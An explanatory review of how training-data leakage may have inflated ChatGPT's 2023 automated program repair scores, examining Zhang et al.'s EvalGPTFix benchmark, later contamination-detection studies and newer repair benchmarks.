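# Data leakage and ChatGPT's program repair results: the 2023 review by Zhang et al.

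## Why suspect that ChatGPT had already seen the bugs it was asked to fix?

Automated program repair is the use of software to fix faulty programs without a human writing the fix. By 2023, much of the field had moved to large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code to predict how a passage continues. Researchers were reporting record scores for one of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Critical Review of Large Language Model on Software Engineering* that these scores were not reliable evidence of repair skill. ChatGPT had learned from the public internet, where the test bugs and their fixes had been available for years, so it might have scored well by remembering the fixes.

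### How repair works, and how researchers score it

A repair tool starts with a program that fails at least one test in its test suite. Each test pairs an input with the output the program should produce. The tool proposes a patch, a change to the program that might fix the bug, and reruns the tests. If any test still fails, the tool discards the patch and tries another. Some earlier tools tried as many as 10,000 patches for a single bug. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes every test.

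A plausible patch can still be wrong, because tests check only some of a program's behaviour. Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Keep the Conversation Going*, give an example from Google's Closure compiler. ChatGPT's first patch to pass the tests checked whether a type was a constructor, but a correct fix must also allow for interfaces, which no test covered. Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, collected 64 plausible patches from five older repair systems and rejected 33 as overfitting, meaning that they passed the tests but failed in other cases. Careful researchers therefore read each plausible patch by hand, and count it as correct only if it matches the developer's own fix or does the same thing.

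Researchers compare repair tools using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two benchmarks matter most here. Defects4J, first released in 2014, collects real bugs from open-source Java projects, along with the developers' fixes. Version 1.2 has just under 400 bugs from six projects, and version 2.0 adds roughly 440 more. QuixBugs, from 2017, has 40 short programs for classic algorithms, each with one bug, in both Python and Java. In a typical example, the greatest-common-divisor function should call itself with `(b, a % b)`, where `%` gives the remainder after division, but the buggy version passes `(a % b, b)`. Given 4 and 5, it calls itself with 4 and 5 again, and never stops.

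### The scores that prompted the review

In January 2023, Sobania, Hanna and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, pasted the 40 Python programs from QuixBugs into ChatGPT and asked whether each had a bug and how to fix it. They first removed the comments, since some revealed the answer. ChatGPT fixed 19 programs in at least one of four attempts, but only two in all four. The researchers then retried the other 21, this time following a wrong answer with a hint, such as an input on which the program failed. That brought the total to 31 of 40. Three of the twelve extra fixes came before any hint, so part of the gain came from simply trying again. Traditional repair tools, which do not learn from examples, had fixed 7.

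In April, Xia and Lingming Zhang (not the Zhang of the 2023 review) went further with ChatRepair, a system that gave ChatGPT the buggy function, the location of the bug, and details of a failing test. When a patch failed, ChatRepair reported the new failure and asked again. When a patch passed, it asked for alternatives to improve the chance of finding one that was correct as well as plausible. ChatRepair correctly fixed 114 bugs in Defects4J 1.2, 48 in version 2.0, and all 40 in QuixBugs. The Defects4J fixes cost an average of 42 cents each.

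Those numbers cover only some of the bugs in each version. Xia and Zhang kept the 255 bugs in version 1.2 that could be fixed by changing one function, and the 82 single-line bugs in version 2.0. They also told the model where each bug was, which removes a hard part of the job, though this was normal practice and the rival tools had the same help. QuixBugs was no longer useful for comparing systems, because ChatGPT fixed all 40 bugs even without any of the feedback.

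### What a leaked fix does to a score

Data leakage, or contamination, occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text. Leakage makes memorisation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a model may retain little of a text it was trained on. The training cutoff is the developer's stated end date for the material in the training data. For the ChatGPT of 2023, it was September 2021, long after both benchmarks had appeared.

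ChatGPT's score on old bugs, such as a 2017 exercise about common divisors, is interesting mainly as evidence of how well it would fix new ones. It can serve that purpose only if the test bugs are also new to the model. If a fix was in the training data, ChatGPT could produce it by working out the fault or by recalling the repair, and running the tests can't show which happened. Reading the patches by hand doesn't help either, because a recalled developer fix matches the original exactly and so passes even the strictest check.

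The most direct way to check for leakage is to search the training data for the benchmark. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, and Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* that there is no easy way to establish contamination without it. They could search the training text of BLOOM, an open model, because its developers had released a tool for doing so. They found only the first sentence of CoNLL-03, a well-known set of news sentences with the names labelled. Even with an open corpus, some doubt remains because a search for exact strings misses lightly altered copies.

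Xia and Zhang checked indirectly for leakage by counting how many of ChatRepair's correct patches were the same as the developer's fix. Across three repair settings on Defects4J 1.2, 77 of 212 (36%) were. This figure is hard to interpret because many of these bugs need only one changed line, and two people working separately would often write the same line. A model might also reword a fix that it had in effect memorised, so patches that differ from the developer's may still come from memory. Xia and Zhang also noted that ChatRepair fixed 34 more bugs than plain ChatGPT did on the same benchmark. That is good evidence that the feedback helps, since the underlying model is the same, but it doesn't show how much of the plain model's score came from memory.

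### The review's four pieces of evidence

Zhang and colleagues could not check directly whether ChatGPT had seen the bugs, so they relied on circumstantial evidence. When they asked ChatGPT whether it was aware of Defects4J, it said yes and listed the benchmark's projects. This is the weakest of their four pieces of evidence, because papers that use Defects4J routinely name its projects, and a model could have learned the list from those papers without having seen any of the patches.

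Sainz and colleagues had already used a more demanding test: they asked ChatGPT for the dataset itself. It reproduced the opening of CoNLL-03 exactly, labels included, and elsewhere repeated the annotators' mistakes, such as "China" marked as a person. The *LM Contamination Index*, a public table that accompanies their work, lists a dataset as "contaminated" if a model can generate its examples and as "suspicious" if the model can only describe some detail or structure. On that scale, the Defects4J conversation counts as "suspicious". The review reports no attempt to get an actual patch out of ChatGPT, which would have been the natural next step.

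Zhang et al. next cite a report that GPT-4, the larger model OpenAI released in March 2023, solved 10 of 10 programming-contest problems from before its cutoff and 0 of 10 from after. The report goes back to a Twitter post by the software engineer Horace He, who had picked some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a contest site. Twenty problems is a small sample, but the result is very unlikely to be luck. If old and new problems were equally hard for the model, the chance that its ten successes would all fall among the ten old ones is 1 in 184,756. The two groups might still differ in something besides their date. For instance, the recent "easy" problems might have been harder than the older ones.

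Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, answered much of that objection in the same month as the review. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023, along with mathematical puzzles from Project Euler, and recorded each problem's official difficulty and how often its name appeared on GitHub, the main public host of open-source code. For problems from before the cutoff, more appearances on GitHub went with a higher success rate, even after the analysis allowed for difficulty. For later problems they found no such positive link. This pattern is what exposure in training would produce, and a change in difficulty over time would not explain it. The result held for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they tested in the same version that Xia and Zhang had used for repair. The contest evidence is therefore stronger than the review made it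 look, although it still concerns writing programs from a description rather than fixing someone else's.

The review's own LeetCode observation is more direct evidence of memorisation. LeetCode is a site of practice problems for programming interviews, and Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT could supply a problem's full description and a solution when given only the problem's number. The number doesn't indicate what the problem asks, so the text must have come from training. The finding is hard to dispute as proof that ChatGPT memorises some coding material, although the review gives no count of how many numbers worked. It is less clear how far this applies to repair. LeetCode solutions appear in thousands of personal collections across the web, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. The fix for one obscure fault in a Java library probably appears in far fewer places.

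The review took the most careful of the four experiments from another paper, *Codex Hacks HackerRank*. Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022) tested Codex, an earlier OpenAI model specialised in code, on 115 Python problems from the practice site HackerRank, and it solved 111 at the first attempt. They then gave Codex only the opening sentence of 88 problems in which that sentence doesn't say what the program should do. Codex still wrote a complete, passing solution for 33 of them. One prompt said only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names, and Codex produced the correct program, which computes the average mark.

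They also changed what some of the problems asked for. One task wanted the sum of the elements in a set, and Codex still wrote the sum when they asked for the product instead. It failed 17 of 20 such variants. This result bears most on the review's argument, though the review mentions only the one-sentence prompts. Completing a task from a fragment shows that the model remembers it, but failing an equally easy variant also shows that the model had relied on memory instead of skill, so its original score overstated what it could do. However, Codex is related to ChatGPT but is not the same model, and the task was again writing code rather than fixing bugs.

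None of the four items shows ChatGPT reciting a patch from Defects4J or QuixBugs. Sobania and colleagues' transcripts come a little closer, because for several QuixBugs programs ChatGPT ignored the bug and offered a complete, working rewrite of the algorithm. The researchers assumed that it was reproducing what it had learned and didn't count these answers as fixes. But correct versions of textbook algorithms are widely available, so these answers suggest that ChatGPT had memorised the algorithms, not necessarily QuixBugs itself. The evidence makes leakage likely and some memorisation of code certain, but it doesn't establish whether memorised fixes account for many of the repair scores or only a few.

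### Was the problem "overlooked"?

Some software-engineering researchers had already considered leakage, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that the field had "consistently overlooked" it. In December 2022, Karmakar and D'Ambros explicitly applied the concern to program repair, remarking that when Codex fixes a buggy snippet, either it can repair programs or it has seen the correct snippet before. Xia and Zhang had also listed leakage among the threats to their own results.

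The clearest counterexample is *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, from the 2023 International Conference on Software Engineering, the field's main conference. They tested ten models whose developers had named their data sources, so they could check those sources for leakage. CodeSearchNet, a common source, contained four of the repositories from which Defects4J draws its bugs, and BigQuery, another common source, contained the entire Defects4J repository. This is firmer evidence of leakage than anything in the review, though it concerns other models.

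Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, HumanEval-Java, to avoid data leakage. They took HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI's researchers had written by hand, translated the Python solutions into Java, and planted a bug in each, for a total of 164 bugs. They left Codex out of their main comparison because it was a black box that they could not train further on repair examples. They ran it separately and warned that its high scores were especially vulnerable to leakage, since OpenAI kept updating it with recent code and possibly with users' input. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper only for its finding that language models beat older repair tools.

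Jiang and colleagues thought data leakage was less of a danger in program repair than in other tasks. They reasoned that training data usually contains the buggy code or the fixed code but not both, so a model never sees the two as a pair. But a model that has memorised the fixed function can write it out whether or not it ever saw the buggy one. The premise also looks doubtful for QuixBugs, which consists of buggy and fixed versions of the same programs.

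The remaining complaint is narrower, and fair. Sobania and colleagues do not list leakage among the threats to their results, and Xia and Zhang raised it but wrote that settling the matter would mean retraining ChatGPT from scratch. HumanEval-Java was not a safe substitute for testing a model like ChatGPT. OpenAI had published HumanEval in 2021, so a model with a September 2021 cutoff could have been trained on the original Python solutions, even if it had never seen the Java versions or the planted bugs. It was easier to use bugs that did not exist until after the cutoff, so Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark, EvalGPTFix, from contest programs that people submitted in 2023.

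## How did ChatGPT do on bugs published after its training data ended?

ChatGPT fixed 51 of the 151 bugs in EvalGPTFix with its first answer. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 35 attempts per bug, it fixed 109. All the bugs date from 2023, long after ChatGPT's training cutoff, so the fixes should not have been in its training data. How impressive these results are depends on how hard the bugs were and what counted as a fix.

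### How Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark

The programs come from AtCoder, a Japanese site that runs programming contests. Entrants submit a program for each problem, and the site runs it on hidden tests and either accepts it or gives a reason for rejecting it. Many entrants whose programs are rejected make a small change and resubmit, which leaves a public record of bugs and the entrants' own fixes.

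Zhang and colleagues collected Java submissions from the 2023 contests and paired each user's rejected programs with that user's accepted program for the same problem. They kept a pair only if the two versions differed by fewer than six tokens, the smallest units of code, such as a name, a number or an operator. They based this limit on the "competent programmer hypothesis", which holds that experienced programmers write nearly correct code and that small changes will fix most of their bugs. They also dropped duplicates, programs of more than 500 tokens, and programs that failed to compile only because the main class had the wrong name. They deleted all comments because these might reveal to the model what the code was meant to do.

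Zhang et al. then reran every program on the contests' own tests, an average of 38 per problem. They kept a pair if the rejected program failed in the way AtCoder had recorded and the accepted one passed every test. That left 151 pairs from 15 problems in Beginner Contests 297 and 298, the two most recent at the time. Contest 297 took place on 9 April (AtCoder, 2023), about 19 months after the September 2021 cutoff. Such recent contests also gave some protection in case OpenAI had updated the model with newer material than it disclosed.

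This selection probably made the bugs easier than average. Every one has a known fix of at most five tokens, and entrants who gave up or had to rethink their approach are not included. Haque, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *FIXEVAL*, assembled a much larger set of buggy and fixed contest programs from earlier years. They found that a model's repairs tended to pass more tests when the faulty Java program was closer to its fixed version, but they saw no such link for Python. The 151 bugs also come from only 15 problems, and some may be the same mistake made by different people, so the results are less certain than they would be with 151 unrelated bugs.

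### One bug in detail

The problem "Count Subtractions" in Contest 297 gives two positive whole numbers, each up to 10<sup>18</sup>. The smaller is repeatedly subtracted from the larger until the two are equal, and the program must print the number of subtractions. Starting from 3 and 8 gives the pairs (3, 5), (3, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 1), so the answer is 4.

Subtracting one step at a time would take too long for inputs like 10<sup>18</sup> and 1, so AtCoder's official solution uses division. If the smaller number goes into the larger one *q* times, the program adds *q* to its count and replaces the larger number with the remainder. It repeats this until one number is zero, then subtracts one from the count, because the last division counts one step past the point where the numbers are equal.

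One entrant got the method right but stored the count as an `int`, a Java type that can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. The program failed on the inputs 9 and 737,738,327,422,964,222:

- 9 goes into the larger number 81,970,925,269,218,246 times, with remainder 8.
- 8 goes into 9 once, with remainder 1.
- 1 goes into 8 eight times, with remainder 0.

The three counts add up to 81,970,925,269,218,255, so the correct answer is 81,970,925,269,218,254. The program printed 1,251,275,726, which is what remains of the correct answer when only its last 32 binary digits fit. Declaring the count as a `long`, which holds 64 binary digits, fixes the bug.

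ChatGPT never found this fix from the code alone. It succeeded after Zhang and colleagues gave it the failing input, the expected output and the actual output.

This program uses Euclid's algorithm, as does the greatest-common-divisor exercise in QuixBugs. A program written for a 2023 contest can contain a new bug and still use an old algorithm. EvalGPTFix therefore guards against recall of particular fixes, but ChatGPT could still draw on what it had learned about standard algorithms, as a human programmer would.

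### What 109 fixes in 35 rounds means

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to software developers. In their basic prompt, they told the model the program had a bug and asked for a complete corrected version, without describing the problem, locating the bug or including any tests. If the answer failed a test, they sent the same prompt again in the next round, and stopped after three rounds in a row produced no new fixes.

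The first three rounds fixed 51, 19 and 5 bugs, or 75 in all. The count reached 109, or 72.2% of the benchmark, by round 32, and the last three rounds added nothing. A bug counted as fixed if any one of up to 35 answers passed, so 72.2% is not the share of ChatGPT's answers that were right. If each answer had only a 5% chance of fixing a certain bug, the chance of at least one success in 35 tries would still be 1 − 0.95<sup>35</sup>, or about 83%.

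ChatGPT fixed 34% of the bugs with a single answer. The remaining 34 fixes after round three took more than 1,200 further answers, because 42 bugs stayed unfixed through those rounds. The 34% figure is more useful for a programmer who asks once and reads the reply. The higher figure from repeated attempts is reasonable for an automatic tool, which can run the tests itself and discard answers that fail. But this only works where good tests exist, and Zhang and colleagues used the same tests to choose the successful answer and to score it.

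ChatGPT's success varied with the reason AtCoder had rejected the program:

| Reason for rejection | What went wrong | Bugs | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation error | Java could not turn the code into a runnable program | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Time limit exceeded | The program ran for too long | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| Runtime error | The program crashed | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Wrong answer | The program printed the wrong output | 102 | 72 (71%) |

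Compilation errors are the easiest to fix, because they usually break a rule of the programming language. One entrant, for example, wrote `S[i]` to get a character from a piece of text, where Java requires `S.charAt(i)`. ChatGPT fixed 87 of the other 128 bugs, or 68%.

The perfect score on slow programs means little, partly because there were only four of them. Zhang and colleagues also allowed ten seconds per test, while AtCoder's own limit is often two, so they would have dropped any program that was somewhat too slow for AtCoder but passed their rerun. The token limit excluded any slow program that needed a different algorithm.

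They ran no matching experiment on contest bugs from before the cutoff, so the 72% doesn't reveal how much leakage had raised earlier scores.

### How ChatGPT compared with other models

Zhang and colleagues tested CodeT5 and PLBART, two older and much smaller language models for code, on the same bugs. They first trained both models to repair contest programs, using 156,000 pairs of buggy and correct programs from Haque and colleagues' collection. Each model then produced its 50 most probable corrections for every bug. CodeT5 fixed 79 bugs and PLBART fixed 41.

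In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that ChatGPT outperformed the two models "by 27.5% and 62.4% prediction accuracy". A reader could easily take these for percentage points, but they are relative shortfalls:

- CodeT5: (109 − 79) / 109 = 27.5%
- PLBART: (109 − 41) / 109 = 62.4%

ChatGPT fixed 72.2% of the bugs in the benchmark, compared with 52.3% for CodeT5 and 27.2% for PLBART, so it led by 20 and 45 percentage points. CodeT5 fixed 27.5% fewer bugs than ChatGPT, which means ChatGPT fixed 38% more than CodeT5.

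CodeT5 was also more useful than its total of 79 fixes suggests, because at least 25 of them were for bugs that ChatGPT missed. ChatGPT fixed 109 bugs and missed 42. Neither of the other models could fix 55 of those 109, so CodeT5 can have fixed at most 54 of the same bugs as ChatGPT. A small model with the right training could therefore fix more than half of what the larger one couldn't, at least when the larger one saw only the code.

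### Giving ChatGPT more information

Zhang and colleagues next tried three longer prompts on those 42 bugs. One added error information (the type of failure and, where it applied, a failing input with the expected and actual outputs). Another added the problem description, and the third marked the faulty line with a comment. They again repeated each prompt until three rounds brought nothing new.

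Prompts with error information fixed the most bugs (25), followed by those with the problem description (18) and the bug's location (10). Some bugs were fixed by more than one type of prompt, so the three types together fixed 34, bringing the total to 143 of 151 (95%). Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since ChatGPT could have made up to 87 attempts at a bug by then. But the basic prompt had almost stopped producing fixes, so most of the gain probably comes from the added information.

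Telling ChatGPT where the bug was did sometimes help where more detailed prompts failed. In another program for "Count Subtractions", the entrant should have read a number with `nextLong()` but used `nextInt()`, which can't handle values that large. Given the problem description or the error, ChatGPT corrected this but also removed the final "minus one", which the program needed. When the prompt pointed to the faulty line, ChatGPT fixed the bug and kept the "minus one".

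In the last main experiment, if a correction failed, Zhang and colleagues told ChatGPT what had gone wrong and asked again, for up to five turns per conversation. They tried this on the 17 bugs that ChatGPT had not fixed with either the basic prompt or the error information, and it fixed nine of them. In some cases it had repaired one fault but missed another, which the next error message showed.

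The dialogue's nine fixes can't all be added to the total, because 109 + 34 + 9 is 152, one more than the number of bugs. Zhang and colleagues chose the 17 bugs for the dialogue without regard to the other two prompts, which had already fixed nine of them (34 − 25). That left only eight unfixed, so at least one of the dialogue's nine fixes must be a repeat, and the true total is between 143 and 151. Zhang and colleagues report 143, which is correct only if the dialogue fixed exactly the nine bugs that the other prompts had already fixed.

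### ChatGPT was much worse at fixing its own programs

Zhang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to solve all 16 problems in the two contests from scratch, with ten attempts at each, and it solved three. For each of the other 13, they took the attempt that passed the most tests and had ChatGPT try to repair it through dialogue, this time for up to 30 rounds. ChatGPT repaired two of the 13.

Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes from how much each program needed to change. The human entrants' programs were within five tokens of a correct answer, while ChatGPT's own attempts were often far from one. This seems right, and it limits what the main result can show. In EvalGPTFix, a person had already chosen a workable algorithm and written nearly all of it, and ChatGPT had to find the mistake. Much real debugging isn't like that. They also acknowledge that small contest programs may not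 represent professional software.

The failures are also evidence that the benchmark hadn't leaked into ChatGPT's training data. A model that had memorised solutions to these contests should have solved more than three of the 16 problems in ten attempts. Because it solved so few, ChatGPT couldn't have produced most of its 109 fixes by ignoring the entrant's code and writing a new solution, although the prompt didn't forbid this.

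### Newer models on harder bugs

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) introduced UOJ-Bench, which tests models on problems from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site. Its repair task, like EvalGPTFix, uses faulty programs that their authors later fixed with small changes. But most of the problems are much harder, up to the level of the International Olympiad in Informatics, and most of the programs are in C++. The model is given the problem description and may change at most 10% of the code.

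The easier repair set has 500 programs that failed the site's standard tests. The harder set has 216 programs that passed those tests but later failed on an input another user found. With one attempt per bug, Google's Gemini 3 Pro repaired 54% of the easier set and 48% of the harder one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repaired 113 of the harder bugs, or 52%, according to Xu and colleagues' breakdown of results.

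These figures are lower than ChatGPT's 72%, but ChatGPT was allowed 35 attempts at simpler bugs. When Xu and colleagues let Gemini make up to 100 attempts at a sample of 50 harder bugs, it repaired 41. The improvement is easier to see in writing programs from scratch, where Gemini solved 17 of the 18 easiest problems and 76 of the 95 at the next level, with one attempt at each. ChatGPT's three out of 16 on AtCoder, in ten attempts, is clearly much weaker, although the problems were different.

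Some of the 2023 patterns still hold. Gemini repaired 68% of the harder bugs when it could also solve the problem from scratch. Like ChatGPT, it could sometimes fix a nearly finished program even when it couldn't solve the problem from scratch, and it repaired 33% of those bugs. Feedback also still helps. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, repaired many more bugs over ten turns with test results than in ten separate attempts. However, the perfect score on slow programs did not carry over to the harder set, where GPT-5.2 repaired 39% of the programs that ran out of time and 56% of those that gave wrong answers.

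AtCoder's own tests were the only check on ChatGPT's 109 fixes, and contest tests can miss mistakes. For UOJ-Bench, Xu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B look for mistakes in 4,854 randomly chosen programs that the site had accepted. With ten attempts at each, it found mistakes in 200, about 4%. Some of ChatGPT's fixes may likewise fail in cases AtCoder never tested, though probably too few to change the overall result.

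Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of leakage by comparing models' results on older and newer problems, using only hard ones to reduce the effect of changes in difficulty. Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B did worse at writing solutions to the newer problems, which suggests that they had memorised some of the older solutions. Their repair scores showed no such decline. Although this result comes from only two models, it gives some support to Jiang and colleagues' view that leakage is less of a danger in repair than in other tasks.

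Models have continued to improve since June. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in October on UOJ-Bench's error-finding task, in which a model must produce an input that makes a faulty program fail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 77% of the easier programs and 67% of the harder ones, while Gemini 3 Pro had succeeded on 61% and 44%. Deng and colleagues did not run UOJ-Bench's repair task, but in Xu and colleagues' results, the models that were better at finding errors were nearly always also better at fixing them.

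## Had leaked benchmarks inflated the earlier repair scores?

Leaked benchmarks probably inflated the earlier repair scores of at least some models, but nobody has measured how much leakage added to ChatGPT's 2023 scores. EvalGPTFix could not measure this. Later researchers tested the old benchmarks directly, but mostly with other models, and their methods don't reliably separate memorization from repair skill.

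### Why the review can't answer the question

Xia and Zhang's ChatRepair, which uses ChatGPT, correctly fixed 162 of the 337 older Defects4J bugs they tried, or 48%, while ChatGPT fixed 72% of the newer bugs in EvalGPTFix. Leakage can't explain why ChatGPT scored higher on the newer bugs, so the two scores must differ for other reasons.

Many differences other than leakage could explain the gap in scores. An EvalGPTFix program is short and self-contained, and needs only a tiny fix, whereas a Defects4J bug sits inside a large project and its fix may change much of a function. Some of the EvalGPTFix bugs are compilation errors, the easiest kind to fix. Defects4J has none, because each of its bugs comes with a test that runs and fails. Xia and Zhang also told the model where the bug was and checked its patches by hand, while Zhang and colleagues did neither in their main experiment.

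QuixBugs is a closer match because its programs are short and its fixes are small, and ChatGPT fixed all 40 of its bugs. Leakage would produce a gap in this direction, but a model could also repair these textbook algorithms from general knowledge.

Running the same pipeline on AtCoder contests from before September 2021 would have helped a great deal. The same filters would have selected the same kind of bug, and ChatGPT would have had the same prompt and number of attempts. If it had then fixed, say, 90% of the older bugs, leakage would have been the most likely reason for the difference between the old and new groups, provided the contests were about equally hard. With 151 bugs in each group, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues already had older contest bugs in the collection they used to train CodeT5 and PLBART, which was, by their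 account, from before 2021.

They don't mention this gap among the limits of their study. They list three others, each with a reply:

- **Small contest programs may not represent professional software.** They reply that contest benchmarks are increasingly popular, and that their programs vary in difficulty and come from programmers with diverse backgrounds.
- **They compared ChatGPT with only two other models.** They reply that CodeT5 and PLBART represented the state of the art in bug fixing, and that their subject was language models, not older repair tools.
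- **Results for ChatGPT and program repair may not carry over to other models and tasks.** They reply that both are important enough to serve as representative examples.

The first reply misses the point, because a popular kind of benchmark can still be unrepresentative. The other two are reasonable for a study of how well ChatGPT repairs programs, but none of the three helps determine whether the earlier scores were too high.

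### Measuring how familiar a benchmark is

Other researchers looked for signs of memorisation in the models themselves. One common measure is negative log-likelihood, which shows how surprising a text is to a model. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. For the token that actually comes next, x<sub>i</sub>, the measure is:

NLL(x<sub>i</sub>) = −log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

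Here p is the probability the model assigned to that token based on all the tokens before it. Suppose three tokens in a row had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Using natural logarithms, their values are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, which average 0.34. If the model had assigned each token a probability of 0.99, the average would be 0.01. An unusually low average over a whole file suggests that the file was in the model's training data.

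A second measure, 5-gram accuracy, tests recall more directly. Researchers give the model the start of a file and check whether the next five tokens it generates match the original exactly. They repeat this from many points in the file and report the share of matches.

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, applied both measures to nine open models. They compared the results on corrected files from Defects4J and other benchmarks with the results on code from GitHub projects started in 2024. They also searched for the benchmarks' source projects in The Stack, a public collection of code that many developers use for training, and found 80% of the Defects4J repositories there.

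The clearest case was codegen-multi, a model from 2022. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on the new Java code, which means it gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 86% on the benchmark and 43% on the new code. Its 5-gram accuracy was 82% on Defects4J and 48% on the new code. Given the opening lines of one corrected function, it reproduced the next twelve lines of the Defects4J solution exactly, including the comments.

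Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, showed little sign of memorisation. The larger of the two versions tested scored 0.53 on Defects4J, not far below its 0.67 on GitBug-Java, a benchmark of 199 Java bugs from 2023 designed to reduce leakage. Ramos and colleagues think this is because Meta trained Llama on far more text, which makes a model less likely to memorise any one file. Even so, they saw the larger version produce parts of some solution files from little context. All these models are now old, and the results do not directly measure memorisation in ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not release the model or the probabilities needed for the calculation.

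### Why low surprise isn't proof

A model can also predict code well because the code is conventional. Defects4J draws on mature, widely used projects, and the 2024 projects may be less regular. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also note that a corrected file usually differs from the buggy one by only a few lines, so a model trained only on the buggy version would still predict nearly all of the corrected file well. The measure therefore can't show that the model has memorized the fix.

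Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, tested how well this kind of measure detects leakage. They used StarCoder, an open model whose training data is public. A program searched that data for near-copies of items from 83 software-engineering benchmarks, and experienced programmers checked the matches by hand. This gave them 1,300 benchmark items, half known to have leaked and half known not to have. They ranked the items by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. Only 40% to 50% of the items with the lowest perplexity had leaked, so the measure did no better than chance.

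That test was hard because the items in the "not leaked" half had also looked similar to training data in the automatic search, and only the manual check had ruled them out. The measure might better separate a famous benchmark from completely new code, but the result is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

Zhou and colleagues found that all 40 QuixBugs programs were in StarCoder's training data, because someone had copied the whole benchmark to GitHub. For Defects4J, the other benchmark in the ChatGPT studies, they confirmed only 2 leaked items out of 483, and for GitBug-Java none.

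The Defects4J figure and Ramos and colleagues' 80% measure different things, so they need not conflict. A project can be in the training data without the version that contains the fix. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their search could miss leaked items. It compared the overall wording of two texts, so it might easily overlook a short function inside a long file.

### Rewriting the bugs

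Another approach is to change how a buggy program looks without changing what it does. Such a rewrite is called a semantics-preserving transformation. This Java code is meant to add up `n` prices:

```java
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
    total += prices[i];
}
```

The bug is `<=`, which makes the loop run once too often. It should be `<`. Here is the same code after four changes:

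```java
int sum = 0;
int i = 0;
while (n >= i) {
    sum += prices[i];
    i += 1;
}
```

The variable `total` is now `sum`, the `for` loop is a `while` loop, the comparison is the other way round, and `i++` has become `i += 1`. The bug is still there and is no harder for a programmer to fix. A model should do about as well on both versions if it analyzes the code, but may do worse on the second if it relies on having memorized the original.

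De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, tried this with seven models. They gave each model the whole buggy function, a failing test and its error trace. They ran each model ten times on the original version of a bug and ten times on the rewritten one, and a run succeeded if at least one patch passed all the tests. The results cover only "solvable" bugs, meaning those the model fixed at least once in the original version.

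| Benchmark | Model | Solvable bugs | Success on original | Success on rewritten | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Defects4J | Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Defects4J | Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
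| Defects4J | Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| Defects4J | StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |
| GitBug-Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | +0.3 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | +1.8 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | −8.7 |

All seven drops on Defects4J were statistically significant, but none of the changes on GitBug-Java were. For some bugs, the results reversed completely. For example, Claude fixed one bug from the Jsoup project in all ten runs on the original version and in none on the rewritten version.

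Part of the drop on Defects4J may come from how De Koning and colleagues chose the bugs. A bug that a model can fix 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, and when that happens, its recorded success rate averages about 12.5%. In ten fresh runs the average would be 5%, so the score would fall by 7.5 points even if the rewriting had no effect. StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1% looks similar.

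The effect almost disappears for bugs that a model fixes at least half the time, so it is probably smaller for Claude. With ten runs per bug, it should never exceed 10 points on average, so it can't explain all of Llama's 16-point drop. A second set of runs on the original versions would have shown how large the effect was.

### Memory or brittleness?

Memorization may not explain the rest of the drop, because harmless changes in wording can make language models perform worse even on code that was not in their training data.

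De Koning and colleagues' best evidence for memorization is that performance tended to drop more on bugs in more familiar code. They could measure familiarity only for the four open models, using negative log-likelihood on the original files, where lower values mean more familiar code. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, lower values went with larger drops, but the correlations were weak to moderate (0.17 to 0.40), and StarCoder2's was not statistically significant. For three of the four models, the drops also grew again in the least familiar code, which brittleness can explain but memorization can't.

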